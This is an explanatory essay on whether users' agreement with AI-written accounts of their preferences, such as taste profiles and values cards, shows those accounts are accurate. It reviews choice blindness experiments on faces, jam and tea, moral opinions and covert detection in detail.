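# Can a user's endorsement of an AI's account of their preferences be trusted as validation?

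## What does it mean to validate an account of someone's preferences by asking them?

A preference account is an AI system's description of what a particular person prefers or values. Suppose a travel assistant goes through two years of a user's bookings and messages and writes, "You value quiet over convenience." The user clicks a button below the sentence marked "that's right". The company that runs the assistant stores the click, and from then on the assistant offers this user hotels on side streets, far from the station.

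Companies now show very large numbers of people AI-written accounts of their preferences and ask whether the accounts are correct. Researchers who build such systems often check them the same way. A user who confirms that an account is correct endorses it. The company wants this endorsement to establish accuracy, meaning that the account matches a measure of the user's preferences taken independently of it. But a user can endorse an inaccurate account, and the company doesn't know whether the same user would have confirmed a different one, such as "you value convenience over quiet", just as readily.

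### How AI systems make these accounts, and what for

The simplest source for an account of someone's preferences is a questionnaire. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, a language model turned participants' survey answers into a plain-English summary, which the chatbot used to tailor its recommendations. The model was told to use only what the person had provided and not to guess at sensitive attributes, so this kind of account stays close to what the person said.

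Accounts built from behaviour involve more guesswork. The prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has an assistant write a third-person profile of its user from their past conversations, including whether the user leans towards fixed routine or novelty. The prompt tells the assistant to mark inferences as inferences, but the paper notes that this does not verify what the assistant writes. *PRISM-X* (2026) used both kinds of source: a model combined people's demographic data, their descriptions of their own preferences and their chat history into a short "user portrait".

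Commercial products usually base their accounts of a user's preferences on records of what the user watched, played or typed. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify writes taste profiles for millions of listeners from their plays, follows, hidden tracks and listening times, plus an optional note from the listener such as "more jazz". Listeners can see the profile, and Spotify's recommendation systems also use it. Since December 2025, Instagram has offered an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape a user's feed, which the user can adjust (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). ChatGPT keeps a memory of its users that includes things it has inferred about them. OpenAI acknowledges that the memory summary page may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide (*ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile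 of you on its own*), so a user who approves the summary may be approving only part of the account.

### Two cases of endorsement used as validation

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short labels for a viewer's interests and uses them to find videos to recommend on a platform with billions of users. To check the labels, the researchers surveyed thousands of people in the United States who had used the platform in the previous week. They sorted each person's recent viewing into groups of similar videos and had a language model label each group. They then picked one group at random, showed the person three videos from it and asked whether they remembered watching them. People who did were shown the label and rated, on a five-point scale, how closely it summarised the topic of the videos and how interested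 they were in seeing more videos about it.

Over 80% answered the summary question with "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% expressed strong interest in more such videos. In a separate survey, 57% preferred the AI labels to a baseline of topics taken from a knowledge graph (a database of named things and the links between them), and another 20% rated the two equal.

The 80% figure measures only whether a label fits three videos, not whether it states a preference. A parent whose child had borrowed the phone could truthfully rate "toy train reviews" as an extremely close summary. The question about wanting more videos comes closer to measuring a preference, and its figure is lower. Wang and colleagues also list the main reasons people gave for being dissatisfied: the system missed some of their main interests, inferred interests from sporadic viewing, mentioned interests they had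 left behind, or repeated itself. A label can have any of these faults and still summarise three videos perfectly. The 57% figure shows which of two labels people liked better, but the better label may still be wrong. In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, nobody rated a label written for a different set of videos, so it is hard to know how much of the 80% a merely plausible label would have received.

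In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted to collect people's values in a form that developers could use to train AI models. They recruited 500 people, representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked about past decisions and what the person had paid attention to when making them. It then used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. Other participants judged which cards were wiser than others, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

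Participants confirmed different things at different moments. In the conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, the chatbot presents a card titled "Religious Adherence" and asks two questions at once, whether it accurately reflects what the participant values and whether it reflects what they would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. The participant answers "Yes exactly", as long as the person ChatGPT is talking to is a Christian. The chatbot replies that the card is specific to the participant and asks whether they would be satisfied with it as it is, and the participant says they would not. It then asks only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot treats the card as submitted, though the transcript shows no revised card.

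After the process, participants answered survey questions, including whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Of those surveyed, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph.

Some participants never saw the card that the model first wrote for them, and this matters more here than those percentages. When the model judged that a card from someone else's interview expressed the same value, it showed the participant that card instead. The participant then said how well it represented what they cared about. The project later checked these merged cards with participants, and 95% felt well represented by theirs. People do share values, so the cards may have been accurate. But one would also expect 95% if people accept any card that roughly matches their values, and the figure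 alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Evidence, consent and satisfaction

Part of the trouble is that a "yes" can do more than one thing at once. It can be evidence that an account is accurate, consent to being treated as the account describes, or an expression of satisfaction with the text or with the experience of getting it.

Consent and accuracy come apart in both directions. Someone who is trying to drink less may approve "you prefer alcohol-free bars" because that is how they want the assistant to treat them, whatever their bar bills show. And people turn down descriptions that have something to them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), a study in which participants compared their own ratings of themselves with ratings inferred by an AI, one participant agreed that they used charm but disputed the word "flirting". The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card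 accepted the description at once and held back permission for one use of it. (The chatbot's assurance that the card would not guide conversations with all users also sits oddly with a project whose purpose was a shared graph of values for training models, so it is not obvious what the final "yes" permitted.)

For some purposes, consent matters most. Klingefjord and colleagues treat endorsement mainly as part of legitimacy, which they take to mean that the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. If that is the aim, people's approval is part of the goal and not just a sign that it has been met, though their approval is weaker if the card they approve misdescribes them.

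Edits made through product controls can be even harder to interpret. An Instagram user who removes "running" from the list of topics may never have cared about running, may have given it up last spring, or may run every morning and be tired of videos about it. Only in the first case was the account wrong from the start. Spotify's system partly addresses this by keeping the listener's notes separate from observed behaviour, so that the model writing the profile can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones.

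Satisfaction is the loosest of the three. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), Sguerra, Epure and colleagues showed employees of the streaming service Deezer AI-written profiles of their musical taste. One employee complained that about a fifth of the time the profiles picked out genres they didn't care about at all and left out genres they loved, but ended the comment by calling the exercise "a fun ride nonetheless".

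### What an account could be accurate about

"You value quiet over convenience" could be a claim about past choices, that the user took the quiet hotel in most bookings where the two conflicted. The company can check that against its own records, and the user's memory adds little. But past choices don't fully capture preferences. The Deezer employee's missing genres were carioca funk and Afrobeat, which the employee loved but seldom streamed, mainly because of not knowing how to find good tracks. A profile that matched the listening data would leave those genres out and so misrepresent the listener's tastes.

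An account of someone's preferences could also be a claim about their future choices. Fazelnia and colleagues hold that no single correct taste profile exists, so one of their tests checks, without asking the listener anything, whether a profile helps predict what its owner plays later. They had a language model rank five tracks, one of which the listener went on to play, and scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for ranking the right track first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The score was 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile, and 0.477 with a randomly chosen stranger's. So the profiles hold information about the particular listener, although, as Fazelnia and colleagues point out, this does not make every statement in them true.

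An account of someone's preferences could also describe what they would want after reflection. A user who books quiet hotels out of habit may decide, on thinking it over, that they would rather be near their friends in the centre. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss an ambitious version of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. The word "value" also suggests something closer to a reflective judgement than to a habit. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, distinguish values, which are what a person deems important, from preferences, which are what a person selects over something else. The travel assistant has seen what the user selects, but the sentence it wrote is about what the user deems important.

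Asking users to confirm an account of their preferences is most necessary where their answers are hardest to check independently. Good records exist of past choices, so an account of them hardly needs the user's "yes". But considered values leave no such record, so the user's word is almost the only evidence available.

### Three explanations of a "yes"

Even if the question is clear and the user means to answer it truthfully, they could come to endorse the account in at least three ways.

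One possibility is recognition, where the user already preferred quiet, compared the sentence with what they knew of themselves, and found that it fit. They would have objected if the assistant had written the opposite. Validation by asking assumes this is what usually happens.

A user may also endorse an account out of suggestibility, the readiness to accept an account because someone presented it, whether or not it is accurate. The sentence is plausible and a little flattering, and it comes from a system that has seen every booking, so the user accepts it, but would have accepted the opposite too. This can happen even when the user is neither careless nor trying to be polite. In experiments on choice blindness, people accept, and often defend, an outcome presented as their own choice when they had chosen something else.

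The remaining explanation is that the user had no settled view about quiet and convenience and adopted the one in the sentence they read. Psychologists have long argued that people construct some preferences while answering a question, so an account offered at that moment could become part of the preference. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They count this as a strength of the method, and it may well be one, but it also means that some of those participants endorsed a description of values they had not held in that form an hour earlier.

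If a user adopts an assistant's account of their preferences, their later behavior can't show whether the account was accurate to begin with. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that they prefer quiet hotels. If the user starts booking quiet hotels because of this, next year's bookings will match the account even though it was wrong when the assistant wrote it. The same will happen, even if the user hasn't changed, if the assistant lists quiet hotels first. A fair measure has to use evidence from before the user saw the account, or choices that neither the account nor the recommendations based on it could have influenced.

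The three can look the same from the outside. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then compare a chart of their values based on their own survey answers with one that a model had inferred from the chats. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that five of the 20 preferred the model's chart, and that the AI had reshaped how participants saw themselves. The model's chart may have captured something true that the survey missed, or it may have been persuasive. A participant in the ASPECT study rated themselves 1 out of 5 for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy, and then learned that the AI had rated them 4. After looking at examples of their own routine compliments, they settled on 2 to 3. The examples were real evidence, so the new rating may be more accurate than the old one. But it could also have landed between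 the two earlier ratings because the AI's 4 simply pulled it upwards.

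## What happens when people are shown a choice they did not make?

In choice blindness experiments, researchers watch a person choose between two options, then hand over the rejected one as if it were the one the person picked. They therefore know that anyone who accepts it is mistaken, whereas nobody knew what rating the ASPECT participant should have given.

### The 2005 face experiment

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) described the first of these experiments. The researchers recruited 120 people, students and non-students with an average age of 26, and told them the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five,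 and some had unlimited time. After six of the choices, the experimenter asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of those occasions, at the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs, the photograph the participant picked up showed the woman they had not chosen.

The experimenter swapped the photographs with a card trick, holding a second card with the other face behind each one. After the participant pointed to a photograph, the experimenter laid both face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The pictures were out of sight for about two seconds. Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The remaining 118 people had three swaps each, for a total of 354 chances to notice.

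The researchers counted a swap as detected concurrently if the participant gave any sign of noticing it when it happened, such as remarking that something had gone wrong with their choice. They measured retrospective detection in an interview at the end. The experimenter began with general questions, such as whether anything had seemed odd, and finished by explaining the trick and asking whether the participant had noticed anything like it. People who said yes went through their photographs and picked out the ones they suspected. The researchers generously counted correct picks even when the same person also picked photographs that had not been swapped. If they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection.

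Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, and 26% when every kind of retrospective detection is included. Neither count can include swaps that people noticed but never mentioned. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) calls this covert detection.

Later papers quote both figures, and some quote others. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of the participants noticed, but 13% is the share of swaps, and the share of people who caught at least one of their three is probably larger. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) reports that 70% of the swaps were still undetected after the interview, but the original total implies 74%. *A first person access* (Petitmengin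 and colleagues, 2013) gives 79.6% undetected, which matches neither count. The safest reading is that people spoke up about 13% of the swaps without prompting, and at most about 26% after an interviewer had told them what to look for.

The similarity of the faces does not seem to explain the missed swaps. Independent raters scored the study's two sets of pairs at 5.7 and 3.4 out of 10 for similarity, and participants did no better with the less similar set. Unlimited viewing time helped, but even people who had unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps when they happened. Inattention does not seem to be a full explanation either. In an earlier computer version with 18 people and men's faces, Johansson and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet those participants detected only 37%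 of the swaps in total.

People also overestimate their ability to notice a swap. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter described an imaginary study in which someone secretly swaps the faces, and asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice. Of those who had just missed all three swaps, 84% thought they would. So a user's confidence that they would spot a wrong description of themselves is weak evidence that they would.

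### Explaining a choice one did not make

Participants who missed a swap still had to explain why they had chosen the face in front of them, and many did so easily. Some of their explanations were confabulations, reasons given sincerely that could not have been the real ones. In the clearest cases, they mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few answers described the face the person had really chosen, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Others were too general to match to one face because they mentioned features that both faces had.

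Johansson and colleagues expected people defending a choice they had not made to sound vaguer, less sure and less involved. Three raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found no difference in detail, confidence or emotion, and the two sets of answers were about equally long. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those answers.

The answers averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "She has nice eyes and a kind smile", and may have been too short for differences to show. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), the researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. They compared word frequencies and used a statistical method that places texts by their patterns of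 word use, and again found very few differences between the reasons for real and swapped choices.

When a user agrees with an AI's account of their preferences, asking them why it is right does little to strengthen the evidence. The reply "Yes, I've always hated noise" may be true, but people give equally detailed and confident replies when defending things they did not choose.

People who miss a swap don't always argue for the choice they were given, though. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) swapped the financial choices of 100 people, who detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. Of the answers from people who missed a swap, 62% kept to the person's initial preference and 20% implied a significant change in it.

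### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Faces might be a special case, since people see them as wholes and struggle to describe the differences. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved the experiment to a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. Each of the 180 shoppers, aged 16 to 80, tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated how much they liked each one, and picked a favourite from each pair. They then sampled the favourite again and explained their choice.

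For one of the two products, the jars were double, with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down, so when the shopper tasted their favourite again, they got the variety they had rejected.

Shoppers noticed 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps immediately, close to the rate for faces, and reported another 6.2% and 6.9% at the end. Hall and colleagues also counted cases in which a shopper said the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time without realising it was a different product. These made up 12.4% of the jam trials and 11.5% of the tea trials, bringing the totals to 33.3% and 32.2%. Without these cases, shoppers detected about a fifth of the swaps.

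Shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps even for the most different pairs (cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and mango and Pernod-scented tea), and they noticed no more than a fifth of those swaps immediately. They could tell the products apart, and those who missed a swap rated the two samples as easy to distinguish, much like shoppers whose samples were not swapped. They were also just as confident in their choice.

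Hall and colleagues told half the shoppers that they would take their favourite home as a gift, expecting this to make them pay closer attention. It made no difference to how many jam swaps they detected. For tea, shoppers who expected the gift detected 19.6% of the swaps, while those who did not detected 46.3%. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that shoppers with nothing at stake claimed to have noticed swaps they had missed than that shoppers expecting a gift kept quiet about swaps they had noticed.

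### Reversed moral opinions

A statement such as "You value quiet over convenience" is more general than a preference for one jam over another. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) comes closer to testing such statements, because participants heard general statements about what they believed. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated abstract principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, including government surveillance of e-mail, prostitution and the sheltering of illegal immigrants.

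The two-page questionnaire was attached to a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions printed underneath. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their marks were beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

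The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed. After each statement the experimenter summed up, "so you do agree that...?" This gave the participant another chance to object, but it also meant that another person was now attributing the reversed view to them.

Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, since reversing a statement changes nothing for someone in the middle of the scale. Participants immediately caught 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. Including the ones they reported afterwards, they caught 44.4% and 50%. Overall, they missed slightly more than half of the reversals. The share of participants who accepted at least one reversal was higher, at 69%, because it includes everyone who missed only one of two.

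Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers read transcripts and judged which side each person argued for. Hall and colleagues counted a view as reversed only if all three raters agreed. By this test, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The same research group found similar results with political opinions before a Swedish general election.

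These participants were looking at their own pen marks, which are normally good evidence of what a person answered, so their mistake in going along with the page was understandable. Almost none of those who noticed a problem suspected a trick. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### What raises and lowers detection

Similarity between the options did not affect detection in the 2005 face study, but shoppers noticed swaps more often between the most different jams and teas than between the most similar ones. The kind of option can matter too. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, although the pairs were about equally similar.

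Strength of opinion has a clearer effect when it is measured by how extreme the answer is. In the moral survey, people caught more reversals of their more extreme ratings, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals where they had marked 1 or 9. People who said their moral opinions were strong in general were no better at catching reversals. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) looked for other predictors of whether people correct altered answers. They asked 118 people in Sweden for their views on 12 political issues, such as the petrol tax and the monarchy, on a tablet that secretly moved three of their marks to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 58.4% of the 347 altered answers.

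People with more extreme answers corrected more of the altered ones. Strandberg and colleagues found little evidence that anything else they measured predicted corrections, including how important an issue was to the person, how sure they were of their view, their interest in politics and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. The corrected marks were, on average, within about 9 points of the originals on a 100-point scale, so people who objected generally knew what their view had been. They were less good at knowing why they were objecting, and in 29% of the corrections they believed they had spontaneously changed their minds.

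Sauerland and colleagues found that children did not consistently notice more swaps when a choice was more relevant to them. They asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between pictures of classroom chairs, vending machines and other school objects, and told some of them that the headmaster would use the answers to decide what to buy. When a swapped chair appeared, these pupils noticed it 11.1% of the time and the others 9.5%, a difference well within chance. Children aged 7 to 10 either chose a favourite toy or judged which toy animal was faster or which toy food was sweeter. They noticed about half of the swaps in both conditions, and the effect of self-relevance was inconsistent. The older pupils may not have cared much about new school chairs, so these results don't rule out an effect for choices people care about deeply.

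### How endorsing an AI's account differs

Some differences between the travel assistant's user and someone holding the wrong photograph should make errors easier for the user to catch. One is that the user knows a machine guessed their preferences. A user who rejects "You value quiet over convenience" only has to think that the software got it wrong, while a participant who rejects a swapped photograph has to doubt either their own memory or the experimenter.

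Marchant and colleagues tested whether people notice more swaps when they expect mistakes. They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the eighth pair, and an actor playing the experimenter came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. Of the students who met the incompetent experimenter, 44% noticed the next swap, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, four pairs later, the groups no longer differed reliably. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced had a smaller effect, again only at first. It also made people slightly more likely to object when nothing was wrong (3.9% of ordinary trials against 2.4%), so part of the effect may be that people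 were readier to complain. A notice that an account may contain mistakes should therefore help, but perhaps not for long, and two years of good hotel recommendations could easily outweigh it.

Warning people doesn't solve the problem either. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. In a later thesis at Lund University, Vogel did tell people to look for false feedback, and some still missed it. Olson, Artenie and colleagues, in *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness*, also conclude that the effect doesn't depend on deception, though they are unsure how far it generalises.

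The question is different too. "Why did you choose her?" presupposes the choice, whereas a button marked "that's right" at least raises the possibility that the account is wrong. In Sauerland and colleagues' study, about a tenth of the pupils objected to the swapped chair when it appeared, but more than half correctly identified it when the researchers later said that they had manipulated some participants' choices and asked the pupils whether theirs were among them. Some may have been guessing, since there were only five choices to pick from. But the opportunity to object isn't enough by itself. Marchant and colleagues' students had a button labelled "I chose the other card" on every trial, and those in the group with no fake error used it for only 18% of the swaps.

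What people do before they answer may matter more. Petitmengin and colleagues found that people detected 80% of the swaps when an expert interviewer had helped them describe how they made the choice, compared with about a third without that help. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot did something a little similar by asking about past decisions before writing a values card, but a travel assistant that shows only a sentence and a button doesn't help users describe how they chose.

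Other differences should make people worse at catching errors. Someone shown a swapped photograph can compare it with one choice they made seconds earlier, but to check a statement like "You value quiet over convenience", a user would have to remember several bookings and work out what decided each one. Delay alone also seems to make errors harder to notice, and an account of someone's preferences may cover years. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* describes experiments in which people picked a person out of a line-up and then saw the researchers present someone else as their pick. Of the 37 people shown the swap straight away, 36 noticed. A different group, shown it 48 hours later, missed 35% of the swaps.

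People may accept an altered answer as their own even when they remember the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people rated how sympathetic they found someone and then saw an altered rating presented as their own. Most of those who accepted the altered rating could still reproduce the original when asked, and they did so as accurately as those who had objected. A user might likewise remember three noisy hotels next to the station and still click "that's right" on an AI's account that doesn't fit them, because nothing prompted the user to compare the two.

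Errors in an AI's account are also likely to be subtler than a swap, which replaces a choice with its opposite. An assistant that has read someone's bookings will more often exaggerate a real preference or mistake the reason for it. People may miss more of these smaller errors, although Strandberg and colleagues found only weak evidence that people corrected an answer more often when the tablet had moved it further. Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because the text contains nothing false to object to. The Deezer employee whose profile left out carioca funk could complain only by thinking of a genre the profile never mentioned.

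## Do these experiments show that people do not know their own preferences?

Someone who accepts the wrong photograph may not know which face they preferred. They may also know but say nothing, or know but fail to use that knowledge. Psychologists were arguing about how much people know about their own choices decades before the first choice blindness experiment.

### The case that people infer their own reasons

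In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain a choice by drawing on general beliefs about what makes people choose things, rather than by looking inward and finding the cause, and they often give the same explanation a stranger would have given.

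*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Lund group that invented the choice blindness experiment, describes Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration. Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in a shopping mall to choose between identical pairs of stockings, and people gave reasons for their choice. People claim less insight into other mental processes. If you ask people how they came up with their mother's name, they tend to say that it just came to them.

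Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell people what answer the researcher expects. For example, a shopper asked why she chose a pair may feel obliged to give a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could be right that she compared the knit of two pairs and still be wrong about what made her choose one.

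Another weakness of the stocking study as evidence about preferences is that the pairs were identical, so nobody had much reason to prefer one to another. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because people choose between two different things. The Lund researchers therefore see them as better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view. People who miss a swap explain the choice they didn't make about as fluently as their real choices, so they may construct both explanations in the same way. Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people while they silently explained their choices of faces. Regions used to think about other people's minds were more active when people explained a swapped face they hadn't noticed was swapped than when they explained a real choice, and no region was more active for real choices. This fits the idea that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others,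 but brain regions have many functions, and the scans can't show that the two kinds of explanation come from the same process.

Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their claim is about the causes of choices. A traveller can know that they like quiet hotels without knowing why. Choice blindness would show that people don't know their preferences only if someone who accepts a swap can't tell that it contradicts what they chose.

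### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

Grassi and colleagues tested that assumption in 2025 by looking for covert, or unspoken, detection. In their first experiment, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of photographs and picked the one in each pair they thought had been rated higher in a photography contest. After 16 of these choices, participants saw a photograph for five seconds and then explained aloud why they had chosen it. In eight of the 16 cases, it was the one they had rejected. An eye tracker measured their pupils during the five seconds because pupils widen when people are surprised.

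Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps during the task. The researchers then told them about the swaps, showed each participant a sheet with all the pairs in a different order, and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants identified 84.45% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked about 3% of the others, which is less than one false alarm per person. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported earlier. Only 7% of the swaps were neither reported during the task nor identified afterward.

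The difference was largest for the first swap, which 10 people reported at the time and 31 identified afterwards. Ten participants never reported a swap during the task, and they did about as well on the sheet as everyone else.

Identifying a swap on a sheet doesn't prove that someone noticed it when it happened. Once people know about the trick, they can look at a pair, remember choosing the lighthouse but talking about the harbour, and infer that the two were swapped. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such later inferences may have affected the results.

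People's comments from before the researchers revealed the trick are better evidence. When the researchers asked only whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 brought up the swaps. Four answered without mentioning the swaps, but three of those four had already reported some during the task. The other seven left no recorded answer. Some participants had also described their hesitation as it happened. At the sixth swap, one said "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image", and explained that they had suspected this earlier but hadn't been sure of themselves.

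The pupil measurements are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not the person reported the swap, and Grassi and colleagues found no reliable difference between reported and unreported swaps. But a person's body may react to a mismatch the person isn't aware of. The best test would be the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, but there were only 16 usable recordings of those, from 11 people. In these recordings, pupils were slightly wider than on ordinary trials, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

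Both sides in this dispute cite an earlier eye-tracking study by the Lund group. Vogel says it found very little difference in pupil size between missed swaps and ordinary choices, and takes this as clear evidence against covert detection. Grassi and colleagues point out that pupils did widen on unreported swaps, though less than on reported ones, and that the Lund researchers attributed this to mental effort. An Argentine study that altered people's political answers also found lower confidence on undetected swaps. Such results suggest that people register something when a swap occurs, but can't establish that they know their answer was changed.

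### Why people kept quiet

People gave ordinary reasons for not reporting swaps. Among participants who reported only some of them, 11 of the 13 who answered the question said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven said they thought something had gone wrong with the computer or the experiment (they could give more than one reason). Of the ten who never reported a swap, nine thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One of them was audibly surprised by the first two swaps, then gave reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen.

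Eight of those ten said that they had made up reasons for the photograph on the screen. This complicates the evidence from people's explanations, because confabulations are sincere by definition and these participants were playing along with what they took to be the task. The raters in the 2005 face study found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices, but they had no way to tell whether an explanation was sincere or the participant was just playing along.

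People were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, and they reported more swaps as the experiment went on. Some of those who did not report a swap seem not to have cared much either way. One participant called the choice "a 50:50 decision", said nothing about the swap, and identified it correctly afterwards. Half the participants believed that correct guesses would improve their chances in a raffle for 50-euro vouchers, but this made no clear difference to how many swaps they reported.

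### The same experiment with faces

The photographs in the first experiment were easy to remember, and participants were guessing what other people had liked, so they had no preference of their own to defend. The second experiment was closer to the 2005 study. Twenty-three people saw pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. There were again eight swaps.

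Participants reported about 60% of the swaps at the time, much as in the first experiment, but did far worse on the sheet afterwards, identifying 43% of the swapped pairs overall and 29% of the ones they had not reported. They neither reported nor later identified about 26% of the swaps.

Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people covertly detected 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. That average describes neither experiment well, because the estimate was 83% for photographs and 29% for faces. The figure for faces is also hard to interpret, because people could identify only 53% of the face swaps they had reported aloud shortly before. They had evidently noticed the rest too, but forgotten which faces were involved.

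A rough estimate of how many unreported swaps people noticed requires two assumptions. The first is that people remember a swap they noticed but didn't report about as well as one they reported. The second is that they pick out a swap they never noticed about as often as they wrongly picked an ordinary pair, which was 9% of the time. The 29% would then mean that people noticed a little under half of the unreported swaps of faces. For the photographs, the same calculation suggests they noticed nearly all the unreported swaps. Both estimates are too high if people worked out some of the swaps only after learning about the trick.

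It is also unclear how far these results apply to experiments with real cards. Grassi and colleagues argue that people probably notice swaps there too, but keep quiet because they doubt their memory or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. That is plausible, since a photograph changing while it lies on a table is harder to believe than a computer error. But when the interviewer in the 2005 study asked participants whether anything had seemed odd, their answers revealed only one more swap that they had noticed. If people had noticed many of the swaps, it would be surprising for almost all of them to keep quiet even then.

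### Missing swaps while looking for them

If people stay silent about a swap because they think it is part of the experiment, telling them to report swaps should remove that reason. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and Hall, 2022) first reported an experiment with such instructions.

In the online experiment described in Vogel's thesis, 200 people chose the more attractive of two faces. They then saw the face they had supposedly chosen and selected the feature that had mattered most to them. Eight times, they saw the wrong face and could reject it by pressing a button labelled "I actually preferred the other face". The half of participants who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them, while the half who had been told to expect and catch them missed 24%.

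It is hard to believe that people in the informed group noticed all of the 24% and chose not to press the button, since they had no need to worry about being rude or spoiling the experiment. But some may have been careless, as paid participants in online studies sometimes are, and others may have come to prefer the second face and felt that the button no longer applied.

These results are compatible with those of Grassi and colleagues. The instructions cut the share of missed swaps by more than half, as one would expect if many people in the uninformed group had noticed swaps without saying so. The instructions probably also made people look more carefully, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. But Vogel's result does contradict the conclusion Grassi and colleagues draw from their data, that there is "no failure of detection". Their experiment with faces doesn't support that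 conclusion either, since about a quarter of the swaps were neither reported nor identified.

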